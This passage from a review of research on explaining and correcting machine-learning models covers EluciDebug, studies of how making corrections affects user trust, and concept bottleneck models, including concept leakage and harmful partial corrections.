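The claim that people corrected the program "up to twice as efficiently" refers to the gain per correction. Both groups had half an hour, but the EluciDebug group made about 108 corrections while the other group made about 182, so the EluciDebug group's advantage was smaller per minute than per correction. The EluciDebug group still finished with the more accurate classifier (0.85 versus 0.77).

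The classifier in the filing-only version always used just ten words, which it chose again after each new label. The EluciDebug group could add words and ended up with about 36. When the researchers retrained both groups' classifiers on every word in the messages participants had filed, the earlier result reversed, and the filing-only group's classifiers scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87.

The retraining also ignored all the changes people had made to the word list. The EluciDebug group's classifiers scored 0.85 with those changes and 0.87 without them but with a full vocabulary. On average, then, participants' 61 word edits improved accuracy no more than letting the program use every word would have.

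The case for word edits is stronger when there are few examples to learn from. People using EluciDebug made quick gains in their first ten corrections, and the filing-only group was never ahead of them after the same number of corrections. But the word controls seem to have drawn people away from filing messages. Three people in the EluciDebug group filed none, while everyone in the filing-only group filed at least 56, more than the EluciDebug average.

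The "52%" improvement in understanding comes from scores of 15.8 versus 10.4 on a test of participants' mental models. Participants read three short messages about swimming and tennis, which were the only messages an imaginary classifier had learned from. They then predicted where it would file 12 new messages and explained why. A researcher who did not know which version each participant had used graded only the explanations.

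Most of the gain came from messages whose folder depended on a word with no obvious link to the topic. On these, the EluciDebug group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the filing-only group 2.8. The groups did about equally well when the deciding word was obvious (7.3 and 6.7). But only the EluciDebug group could see a word list during the test, much like the one in the program. The result therefore shows that people could read the display and reason from it, but it is weaker evidence that they had learned how the classifier worked and could predict its behaviour without the list.

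People understood the folder-size bars much less well, even though the bar chart was faithful and sat in the middle of the explanation panel. On questions where the deciding factor was the number of messages in each folder, the EluciDebug group averaged 1.8 out of 8 and the filing-only group 0.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people in both groups got none of these questions right.

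Across all 77 participants, those with higher test scores tended to have more accurate classifiers (correlation of 0.28). The EluciDebug group scored higher on both measures, which alone could produce this correlation, so it doesn't show that understanding led to better corrections. The study also had no group that could see the explanations but not edit them, so some or all of the benefit may have come from reading alone.

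People liked EluciDebug more than the system it was compared with, rating its helpfulness 4.8 out of 6 versus 4.3. The researchers found no evidence that it felt like more work. They did not measure trust, or whether people became better at spotting individual wrong predictions.

### Models too large to show

EluciDebug can show its user everything that decides a prediction because the classifier only multiplies a few numbers together. Keeping the word list short enough to read makes the classifier perform worse. With the same labels, the filing-only group's classifiers scored 0.77 on ten words and 0.94 on all of them. Kulesza and colleagues left open whether the approach would work with other kinds of model. A readable explanation of a large neural network has to simplify the network or leave most of it out.

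People tend to fill the gaps when an explanation leaves things out. Every participant in the 2013 music study thought at some point that the recommender had information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of what it used. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, address this kind of mistake by pairing explanations so that each conveys what the other doesn't. For example, a list of the words that counted most in one message might lead a user to think that those words always decide the folder. A second message with the same words but a different prediction would correct that impression.

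Another option is to keep the detail but reveal it gradually. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared short and detailed explanations of a model's training data. People who could open the detailed version step by step took in significantly more than those who saw a summary, and reported a similar mental load. Showing all the detail at once did not consistently help people critique the data better than a summary did. People found the summaries more comfortable.

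Each bar in EluciDebug controls a number in the classifier's own formula, so the program can carry out an edit exactly. If the bars belonged to a simpler model that imitated a neural network, users could still read them as a partial explanation, but dragging one would change the imitation and leave the network as it was. The software would then have to work out which change to the network the user had in mind, and many might fit. A hook like the one in Gehrmann and colleagues' summariser avoids this problem because the user's edit changes a value the network uses.

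## Seeing an explanation versus being able to correct it

The EluciDebug study couldn't separate the effect of reading explanations from the effect of making corrections. Later experiments varied explanations and the ability to make corrections independently, so some people could correct the model without seeing explanations.

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied explanations and feedback separately in an experiment with 180 people, using the same kind of classifier and the same topics as EluciDebug. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email and reviewed 20 messages that the classifier had labelled as hockey or baseball. Half of them saw the three most influential words highlighted in each message. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named the three words the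 classifier should use. The classifier had learned from only 16 messages, was 76.5% accurate, and got five of the 20 wrong. A second experiment with another 180 people used a classifier that had learned from 200 messages, was 94.4% accurate, and got two wrong.

The feedback did not change the classifier during the session. Participants knew this and expected the classifier to learn from it afterwards. Their ratings therefore reflect the experience of giving feedback, not of using a better classifier. The table shows the share who agreed that they would be frustrated using the classifier for the job.

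| | Weak, no explanation | Weak, explanation | Strong, no explanation | Strong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 50% | 73% | 7% | 23% |
| Correcting labels | 27% | 62% | 20% | 27% |
| Naming words | 23% | 48% | 20% | 10% |

### Explanations made people warier of weak models

With the weak classifier, explanations significantly increased frustration and reduced trust. Frustration rose by 23 to 35 percentage points in every row of the table. Smith-Renner and colleagues found no significant interaction between explanations and feedback, although they had expected explanations to be most frustrating for people who could do nothing about the flaws they saw. Participants' comments suggest they were annoyed mainly because the classifier was bad, and the highlighted words made that obvious.

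With the strong classifier, explanations had no significant overall effect on frustration or trust. They seem to have lowered people's opinion of the classifier mostly when it performed poorly, as calibrated trust in the whole system requires. Participants never had to decide whether to rely on an individual label, so the experiments don't show whether explanations would have helped with that decision.

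*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern when the same people taught a weak model and a stronger one. The 36 participants judged whether people in census records earned more than $80,000 a year. The weak model started with two labelled examples, and the stronger one had learned from 200 more. Both used active learning, so participants labelled the 20 cases with the least certain predictions, and the model was retrained after every answer. One group of 12 only gave answers, a second also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a bar chart of the features behind it, such as occupation and marital status.

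People who saw the chart rated their trust in the weak model lower than their trust in the stronger one (2.42 and 2.99 out of 5). Those who only gave answers trusted the two about equally (3.14 and 3.00). The difference between these patterns was significant (p = 0.03). Seeing the prediction without the chart did not help people adjust their trust in this way.

But the chart also appeared to anchor some people on the model's view. Ghai and colleagues measured participants' knowledge of the task with 20 practice questions. People who had done well in practice gave more accurate answers when they saw the chart with the prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. People who had done badly gave less accurate answers with the chart, and a larger share of their agreements with the model were mistaken (p = 0.05 for the interaction with task knowledge). With 12 people in each group and many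 comparisons, this is more a warning sign than an established effect. The chart made people warier of a weak model overall, but it may also have led less knowledgeable people to accept more of the model's mistakes, which a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown.

### Correcting a model can lower opinions of it

In Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment, people who could give feedback trusted the weak classifier more than people who could not. With the strong classifier, the only significant difference between individual groups was that, among people who saw no explanations, those who had to name words trusted the classifier less than those who gave no feedback.

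*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports a drop in trust with a different task. The 153 participants reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes and included 18 mistakes, either missed faces or boxes around something else. One group marked each photograph as right or wrong, understanding that the researchers would receive their answers. The other group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, believing that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds.

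For some people in each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. For others it stayed at 80%, and for the rest it fell from 90% to 70%. The researchers expected people to gain trust if the system improved after their corrections and lose it otherwise. Instead, people who made corrections trusted the system less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, with no sign that this depended on whether it improved. Both differences were statistically significant but small, with corrections accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings and 3.5% in accuracy estimates.

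People did notice the changes. Those who saw the system improve rated its progress much more highly than those who saw it get worse, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) found the same in two larger experiments, in which a total of 713 people moved misplaced boxes onto blurred faces. Their ratings of accuracy and trust did not differ significantly between systems that improved, stayed the same or got worse (p = 0.909 and 0.821). Because everyone in these experiments made corrections, the experiments can't show whether correcting lowers trust.

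*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), by the original team, is the closest thing to a replication. It used the face task again to separate the effect of making corrections from the effect of believing that the system learns from them. The study reused data from two of the 2020 groups and added two new groups, for a total of 107 people. All of them saw a system that stayed at 80% accuracy. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference to any rating.

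According to the paper's abstract, correcting lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the detailed results are weaker. The effect on trust was not significant, and the effect on perceived accuracy narrowly missed significance (reported as p = 0.050). People who made corrections gave significantly more negative ratings of how the system had changed, although it had not changed. The sample was smaller than in 2020, so a small effect on trust could easily have gone undetected. Still, the new groups were the only independent evidence in this experiment, and they did not confirm the original finding about trust.

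Two further experiments in the 2026 paper, with 144 and 94 people, used a classifier that predicted whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. Everyone saw the five words that had contributed most to the prediction. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the predictions, and others also revised the list of words. People saw the same explanations whether or not they could correct them, so this is close to the comparison that the EluciDebug study lacked. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, perceived accuracy or how relevant they found the words. In both experiments, people came to believe the system was improving, even though its accuracy stayed at 80%.

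Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how subjective the corrections are. A face is either in the box or not, so fixing a box corrects an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which words matter most in a passage, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the system to think as they do. This is plausible, but the face task also lacked the kind of explanation the text task provided, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity within a single task.

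### More accurate trust, or just annoyance?

A drop in trust could be a good thing if correcting mistakes makes them more memorable, because someone who remembers a system's mistakes may judge it more accurately. Alternatively, people may resent the extra work and think less of the system however good it is. Honeycutt and colleagues raised both possibilities in 2020 but leaned towards the first explanation.

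The evidence doesn't suggest that correctors' trust was more accurate. Both groups in the face task judged every photograph, and the researchers excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 75% of the mistakes, so the correctors weren't discovering mistakes that the others had overlooked. In the 2026 paper, the team describes the 2020 correctors as underestimating the system's accuracy. Correctors in the follow-up were also more likely to think that an unchanging system had got worse. Mistakes may well have stuck in their minds, but this seems to have distorted their judgement.

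Effort explains the face results about equally well, because a wrong box took more work than a right one. It fits the text experiments less well, since revising a list of words is also work and did not lower trust. Smith-Renner and colleagues' results are mixed. People who named words had to do so for all 20 messages, including those the classifier got right. With the strong classifier, they did a lot of work with little to fix, and trust fell among those who saw no explanations. With the weak classifier, the same work was associated with higher trust.

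The wording of the questions may account for some of this, though nobody has tested that directly. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people *would* trust the classifier with their boss's email, and many participants expected it to improve. People who had named words for the weak classifier were more willing to trust it in future than people who had given no feedback, but they rated its current ability to tell hockey from baseball lower. Honeycutt and colleagues used trust statements about the present, such as whether the system "performs reliably".

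These results support the claim that fixing obvious mistakes can lower people's opinion of how well a system currently works, sometimes by more than the system deserves. That claim is narrower than the title of the 2020 paper. The results don't establish whether memory or effort is responsible. An experiment could separate the two by requiring as much work on correct outputs as on wrong ones.

Effort has a clearer effect on what people do. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a mistake made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag mistakes. A control meant to help people fix mistakes can therefore increase over-reliance if it takes extra work to use,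 regardless of how it affects their stated trust.

People can still be selective about which of a system's suggestions they follow when corrections are easy. In Pesenti and colleagues' first experiment, where moving a box took one drag of the mouse, people's final boxes overlapped with the system's by 80% on average when the system was right and 18% when it was wrong. People who saw most of the system's mistakes early also followed wrong boxes slightly less often on difficult images, although their trust ratings were no lower.

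### Whether the corrections helped

Smith-Renner and colleagues applied everyone's feedback to the classifiers after the experiments. Corrected labels raised the weak classifier's accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6% on average, and named words raised it to 86.2%. The strong classifier gained much less, rising from 94.4% to 95.1% with labels and 95.8% with words. Words improved accuracy more in both cases, but each person supplied about 60 words and 20 labels.

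Seeing explanations made almost no difference to how useful the feedback was (less than 0.2 percentage points). People who saw the words the classifier had highlighted chose them somewhat more often. For the weak classifier, these words made up 28% of their choices, compared with 21% for people who hadn't seen them highlighted. In this task, people could tell the classifier what mattered without knowing what it had used. But hockey and baseball are familiar topics, and explanations might help more where people don't already know the right features.

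People who gave feedback were right to expect the classifier to improve, but many who gave none also expected improvement. In the first experiment, 76% of people who named words, 59% of those who corrected labels and 47% of those who gave no feedback expected the classifier to do better on new messages. Just over half of the no-feedback group also predicted that it would now correctly classify a message they had seen it misclassify. Some explained that it would learn from its mistakes, although it had received no corrections. Explanations did not significantly affect these expectations.

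In Ghai and colleagues' study, 20 answers raised the weak model's accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the stronger model's. Explanations made no significant difference to either result. As a model improves, its uncertain cases also get harder for people, and participants answered only 54% to 59% of the stronger model's questions correctly.

People gave lower ratings to the explanations behind wrong predictions than to those behind right ones. Their most common kind of comment was a request to change how much a feature counted, such as when someone said the model put "too much weight" on being married. The software couldn't act on these ratings or comments because it retrained the model only on people's answers.

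## Correcting the concepts behind a prediction

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that people can correct partway through, at a list of named concepts. It has two parts. The encoder turns an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into a score for each concept on the list, such as "striped chest" or "white throat". The predictor, which is usually much simpler, computes the answer from those scores alone. If *x* is the input, *g* the encoder and *f* the predictor, the answer is

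*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

A user who disagrees with a score can replace it, and the software runs *f* again on the edited list. The input affects the answer only through the concepts, so an edit changes a value that the network uses, as editing a hook does in Gehrmann and colleagues' summariser.

Suppose a model distinguishes two North American birds, the Savannah sparrow and Le Conte's sparrow, using only two concepts. Scores run from −1 (clearly absent) to 1 (clearly present). The predictor gives "striped chest" a weight of +1.5, because stripes point to a Savannah sparrow. It gives "warm eyebrow", meaning a yellow or orange one, a weight of −1.2, because that points to Le Conte's. For one photograph, the encoder produces −0.5 for the stripes and 0.2 for the eyebrow. The weighted total is

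1.5 × (−0.5) + (−1.2) × 0.2 = −0.99.

The formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ) turns a total *t* into the probability of a Savannah sparrow, here 0.27, so the model answers Le Conte's. But the user sees stripes on the bird's chest and sets the stripe score to 1. The total becomes 1.5 − 0.24 = 1.26, the probability rises to 0.78, and the answer changes to Savannah.

### Three ways of training

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea and compared three ways of training these models. All three need examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the right answer.

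Independent training teaches the two parts separately. The predictor learns from the true concepts, although in use it will receive the encoder's estimates. Sequential training teaches the encoder first and then trains the predictor on the encoder's estimates, so the predictor can adapt to the encoder's usual mistakes. Joint training teaches both parts at once by minimising

answer error + λ × concept error,

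where λ sets how much the concepts matter. If λ is close to zero, the network can use the concept scores for almost anything that improves the answer.

On photographs of 200 bird species, the joint model got 19.9% wrong, compared with about 24% for the other two and 17.5% for an ordinary network with no concepts. On knee X-rays graded for arthritis, all three did slightly better than the ordinary network. Correcting the concepts improved the results further. Supplying the true values of just two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The independent model was the most accurate once every concept had been corrected, as expected, since its predictor had learned from true concepts. But a joint X-ray model with a λ of only 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true values.

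In these tests, a program rather than a person looked up the true value of each concept and inserted it. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic, because the test assumes that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species look alike. A real user also has to notice which concepts are wrong, decide whether they are worth fixing, and then decide whether to believe the new prediction.

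### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people change the concept scores with sliders. In one study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified 70% of the images correctly. Half the participants also saw heat maps of the image.

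Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders, making 93 changes across 32 of the 120 cases. About half of the changes looked like corrections, in which someone moved a slider once, close to one end. The rest looked like experiments to see how the model would respond. Only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. People who saw heat maps made just 11 of the 93 changes.

Furby and colleagues measured trust by agreement with the model. Participants agreed with the model's first diagnosis in 81.8% of cases where they didn't use the sliders and 65.6% of cases where they did. Since 65.6% is closer to the model's 70% accuracy, the researchers concluded that the sliders helped people calibrate their trust and that people who didn't use them trusted the model too much.

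The figures don't support this. Participants chose when to use the sliders, and they may have done so mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis. A person can also agree with a model about as often as it is right without having calibrated trust, as Ben did in the earlier example by reversing two answers at random. And agreement is a weak measure of trust, because a doctor who ignores the model will often reach the same diagnosis. These doctors were right 78% of the time, and the model 70%. If the doctors had ignored the model, and their mistakes were unrelated to its own, they would still have agreed with it in about 61% of cases (0.78 × 0.7 + 0.22 × 0.3).

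Furby and colleagues treat lower agreement with the model as a sign of better calibration, but then confusingly write that "interventions increased trust" because agreement rose from 65.6% to 78.1% in the cases where people used the sliders. The higher figure counts a doctor as agreeing if the diagnosis matched the model's either before or after a change, so this measure could not fall below the initial 65.6%. With only two possible diagnoses, any change that flipped the model's answer guaranteed a match. Agreement with the model's final answer was still 65.6%.

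Participants who used the sliders were about as accurate as those who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%). Everyone had the model's help, so the study can't show whether the doctors would have done as well without the model.

In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 14 games of blackjack with a model recommending moves. One model recommended the best move 98.9% of the time and the other 81.3%. Some players saw only the recommendation, while others also saw concepts such as the total value of their hand. Of the 52 players who had sliders, 23 used them.

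Here agreement was higher when players used the sliders (86.7%) than when they didn't (77.1%), the opposite of what happened with the doctors. But the higher figure again counts a match at any point, and agreement with the model's first recommendation was almost identical (76.7% and 77.1%). Furby and colleagues also wrongly compare agreement with the models' accuracy at detecting concepts (99.8% and 96.4%) instead of the accuracy of their recommendations. This makes players with the weaker model look more distrustful than they were, since they followed 75% of its recommendations and it was right 81% of the time.

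Showing players the concepts raised their share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the stronger model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the weaker one (p = 0.042, one-sided). Using the sliders brought no significant further gain, but with only 13 people in each of the eight groups, the study could easily have missed one.

In both studies, people's changes often made the concepts more accurate but not the model's answers. The weaker blackjack model was the main exception. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weighted the concepts differently than people would.

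### Phishing emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger studies. In the first, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people classified birds as Savannah sparrows or Le Conte's sparrows.

In Bogani and colleagues' study, each participant worked in one of four conditions: no support, the model's answer only, the answer with a fixed display of concepts, or the answer with concepts they could edit. All participants in Furby and colleagues' expert study had sliders, so it had no equivalent of the first three conditions. Bogani and colleagues' participants each classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. They did not learn whether their answers were correct, and the five most accurate people in each condition won a £5 bonus.

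Both models used six concepts, displayed as boxes that were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. Clicking a box set the concept's score to 1 or −1, and clicking again restored the original score. The boxes didn't show how strongly the model had detected a concept, so the same boxes could appear with different answers. In the invented sparrow model, scores of 0.9 for stripes and 0.2 for the eyebrow would give two blue boxes and the answer Savannah. Swapping the scores would leave both boxes blue but change the answer to Le Conte's. Bogani and colleagues warned participants about this. The table shows the share of items people classified correctly.

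| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Model alone | 80% | 80% |

With emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy, and they did not differ significantly. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people with no support. But they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer, so it is not clear that the concepts added anything. In either study, people who could edit the concepts did not do significantly better than people who could only read them.

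The two items that the model got wrong are a better test of reliance. With emails, people who saw fixed concepts classified 68% of these items correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.047). People with editable concepts scored between these two groups and did not differ significantly from either. People with no support did about as well as those with fixed concepts, so the model's answer on its own may have misled people, and the concepts may have helped them resist it.

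With sparrows, support helped people only when the model was right. They classified 89% to 90% of these items correctly with concepts, 85% with the answer only and 74% with no support. When the model was wrong, people with editable concepts were right 60% of the time. The paper's averages imply roughly 70% with no support, 55% with the answer only and 50% with fixed concepts. None of these differences was significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, but they suggest that some people accepted the model's wrong answers and that showing them the concepts did not clearly prevent this.

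### What people edited

People changed concepts the model had got wrong more often than those it had got right, but they left most of the mistakes in place. With emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. With sparrows, the figures were 33% and 5%.

Editing concepts was associated with higher accuracy for sparrows but not for emails. People classified 88% of sparrows correctly when they had edited at least one concept and 79% when they hadn't. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The sparrow result doesn't show that editing caused the higher accuracy, because people may have made more edits when the bird's features were easy to see.

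Bogani and colleagues chose the two tasks to differ in how familiar they were and how easy their concepts were to recognise. Most people know what a fraudulent email looks like, but whether an email has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion. Sparrows are less familiar, but a striped chest is easy to check. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts, they initially agreed on 90% of them for the sparrows and 74% for the emails. The researchers conclude that editable concepts are most useful when people find the task difficult and the concepts easy to recognise.

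There was also much less to gain from correcting the email concepts. Replacing the encoder's estimates with the true concepts raised the email predictor's accuracy only from 92.3% to 93% on a large set of test emails, while it raised the sparrow predictor's from 81.4% to 100%. Even perfect corrections to the email concepts would therefore have helped very little on average, although the emails in the study included a larger share of the model's mistakes. Familiarity and clarity may matter as much as Bogani and colleagues say, but this comparison can't separate their effects from the difference in how much correction could help.

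In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, people with fixed concepts tended to reject the model's correct answers more often when some of the concepts were wrong, but people who could edit the concepts did not (p = 0.042 for the difference). Perhaps editing reassured people by letting them fix a wrong concept and see that the answer stayed the same. No item in this analysis had more than two wrong concepts, and neither group's trend was significant on its own.

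### The third who never made an edit

About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did so (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow study, the average for editable concepts rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). The paper's claim that editable concepts can outperform an unexplained answer depends on this result.

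Leaving them out makes the comparison unfair, because people who chose to edit may have been more motivated or already better at the task. The group that saw only the model's answer presumably included similar numbers of less motivated people, but nobody could identify and remove them. With everyone included, the result was 83% versus 79%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.637).

The scores of the people who never made an edit also point to self-selection. They had effectively the same display as the group with fixed concepts, so they should have scored about the same, 82%. The averages imply they scored about 77%. With only 30 people, the gap could be chance, but we would also expect it if less engaged participants were more likely to leave the boxes alone.

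Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may have played a part, but argue that it can't explain the whole result, because excluding participants who never edited did not produce a comparable improvement in the email study. Their supplementary tables weaken this argument. Excluding these participants raised the odds ratio for a correct answer with editable concepts, relative to no support, from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 for sparrows. The increase was smaller for emails, but it occurred even though making edits was not associated with better answers in that study.

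A different imbalance may have worked against the editable display. In the sparrow study, the researchers excluded 196 people who failed an attention check. Of these, 130 were in the group with no support, 38 were in the group that saw only the model's answer, and nine were in the group with editable concepts. The comparison groups may therefore have lost more of their careless participants.

In both studies, average trust in the model did not differ significantly between the three groups that used it. People who edited concepts gave lower ratings than people who saw only the answer on just one of the questionnaire's eight statements, "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user". This difference appeared only after the researchers excluded people who could edit but never did. On a seven-point scale, the median rating was 3.5 instead of 4 for emails and 4 instead of 5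 for sparrows.

Making corrections may have lowered people's opinion of the system, as in some of the studies described earlier, but people who had noticed mistakes may simply have been more likely to make edits. The lower ratings were not more accurate, since the statement was true. The model got 80% of the items right, while unaided participants got 76% and 73%. People were more confident in their own answers with editable concepts than with no support in the sparrow study, but not in the email study.

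### Concepts that carry hidden information

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept score can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. The display may therefore be unfaithful, even though the predictor uses only the concept scores.

Suppose two species both have striped chests, and joint training leads the encoder to score the stripes at about 0.6 for one species and 0.9 for the other. Both scores correctly indicate stripes, so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the predictor can use the difference between them to tell the species apart. If the encoder misses the stripes on a bird of the first species and the user correctly changes the score to 1, the prediction will move towards the second species, which is the wrong one.

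*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. The model may therefore learn to encode signs of spread in its score for the tumour's appearance. A doctor reading that score would not know what it was based on, and correcting it could change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the tumour's appearance.

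Parisini and colleagues distinguish leakage about the answer from leakage about other concepts. They define both using mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one quantity by knowing another. Leakage about the answer occurs when you can learn more about the answer from a concept's score than from the concept's true value. In one test, the right answer was yes if either of two concepts was present. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right (λ = 0.01), the scores for the first concept resembled the answer more than the concept. In their experiments, measures of both kinds of leakage were good predictors of how well models responded to corrections.

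*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives a simpler measure, which is how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 85%, the extra five percentage points must come from something other than those concepts.

Leakage might explain why Furby and colleagues' participants improved the concepts without improving the answers, but the study didn't test for it. Leakage is less likely to have affected Bogani and colleagues' results, because they trained the two parts independently and the sparrow encoder learned its concepts from other species.

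### Preventing leakage or accepting it

The most direct way to prevent leakage is to train the two parts independently and reduce each score to a yes or no before it reaches the predictor. The predictor then can't use the difference between a 0.6 and a 0.9, but this usually lowers accuracy. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalizes leakage during training. Inserting the true concepts then made the model more accurate, whereas doing the same in a leakier model made it less accurate.

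*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scores with text. One model describes an image in several captions, software removes any names of species or other categories, and a second model classifies the image from the captions alone. This method classified 76.9% of images correctly on the 200 bird species, compared with 84% to 87% for the strongest concept models that use the image. Cagliyan and colleagues call the design free of leakage, and it does rule out hidden numerical signals, but a captioning model that recognises a species might still describe its typical features instead of what is visible in the photograph.

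They also report a "human intervention" test that used a program instead of people. The program added a phrase typical of the correct species to each caption, which raised accuracy on the most difficult birds from 41.7% to 55.5%. Choosing the phrase required the correct answer. The test shows that the classifier responds to changes in the text, but a user who already knew the species wouldn't need the classifier's help.

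*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is harmless and even necessary. Lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, because they are expensive to produce and nobody can anticipate everything a task will require. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly if it can use only the concepts it has. Many models therefore also give the predictor a side channel, an extra set of unnamed numbers. The paper proposes training such models to give good answers when every concept has its true value, so that a user could correct the concepts and still benefit from the side channel.

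This is a reasonable defence of the model's accuracy, but it weakens the case for the display. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms for explanations, a list of concepts beside a side channel may be sound but can't be complete. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concepts are incomplete. Such concepts do leave out something that matters to the task, but without leakage users can at least see everything the predictor used.

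### When fixing one mistake makes things worse

A model trained to do well when every concept is corrected won't necessarily do well when only some are, and users will usually correct only some. Even in the sparrow study, which had only six concepts, people left two thirds of the wrong ones uncorrected.

Partial corrections can cause harm even without leakage, when two mistakes cancel out. In the invented sparrow model, suppose the bird is a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest and, unusually, a warm eyebrow. The encoder misses both, scoring the stripes at −0.2 and the eyebrow at −1.

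| | Stripes | Eyebrow | Total | Probability of Savannah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | −0.2 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Eyebrow corrected | −0.2 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Both corrected | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

The model's initial prediction is correct. If a user notices only the eyebrow error and fixes it accurately, the prediction becomes wrong. Correcting the stripes as well makes the prediction correct again, though with less confidence than at the start.

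*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a side channel creates further risks. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed that leakage should be harmless under two conditions. The side channel should contain everything about the answer that the concepts leave out, and each concept's contribution should stay in its own score. Verghese and colleagues proved that a correction can increase a model's error by any amount even when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly. The predictor learns to use the concepts, including the encoder's usual mistakes, together with the side channel. A correction changes the concept but not the side channel, which can produce a combination the predictor never encountered in training.

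They then tested how often this happens with photographs of birds. They made 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained models on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error at some point rose above its level before any corrections.

Verghese and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the model during training whenever correcting one more concept increases its error. If *S* is the set of concepts already corrected and *i* is the next one, the penalty is

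max(0, error after correcting *S* and *i* − error after correcting *S*).

Training samples these steps at random because 50 concepts have too many combinations to check them all. Adding the penalty reduced the share of orders with a harmful point from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on the scale used in training. The models still identified about 78% of the birds correctly.

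The remaining harm was therefore common but very small when averaged over many photographs, though it may have been larger for some of them. The test also supplied true values in random order, whereas people start with whatever looks wrong to them and sometimes make mistakes.

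## Inspecting a program learned from demonstrations

Correcting a concept changes one prediction, but correcting a program that the system will run many times can change everything it does from then on. Researchers have long tried to let people create programs without writing code. In one approach, programming by demonstration, a user performs a task and the computer works out a program that repeats it. Lau, an IBM researcher who drew lessons from three such systems, wrote that the technology had led to many publications but had not been widely adopted, and that usability remained a critical barrier.

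Simply displaying the program doesn't solve this. Expert users of FlashExtract, a Microsoft tool that learns from examples how to extract data, complained that they couldn't see what it had learned. Microsoft added an option to display the program, but one of the users suggested in response that they couldn't understand it.

A system from 2025 learns soccer tactics from people who act them out while explaining what they are doing. It hides the code and plays back what it has learned as a demonstration with an explanation.

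### From demonstration to program

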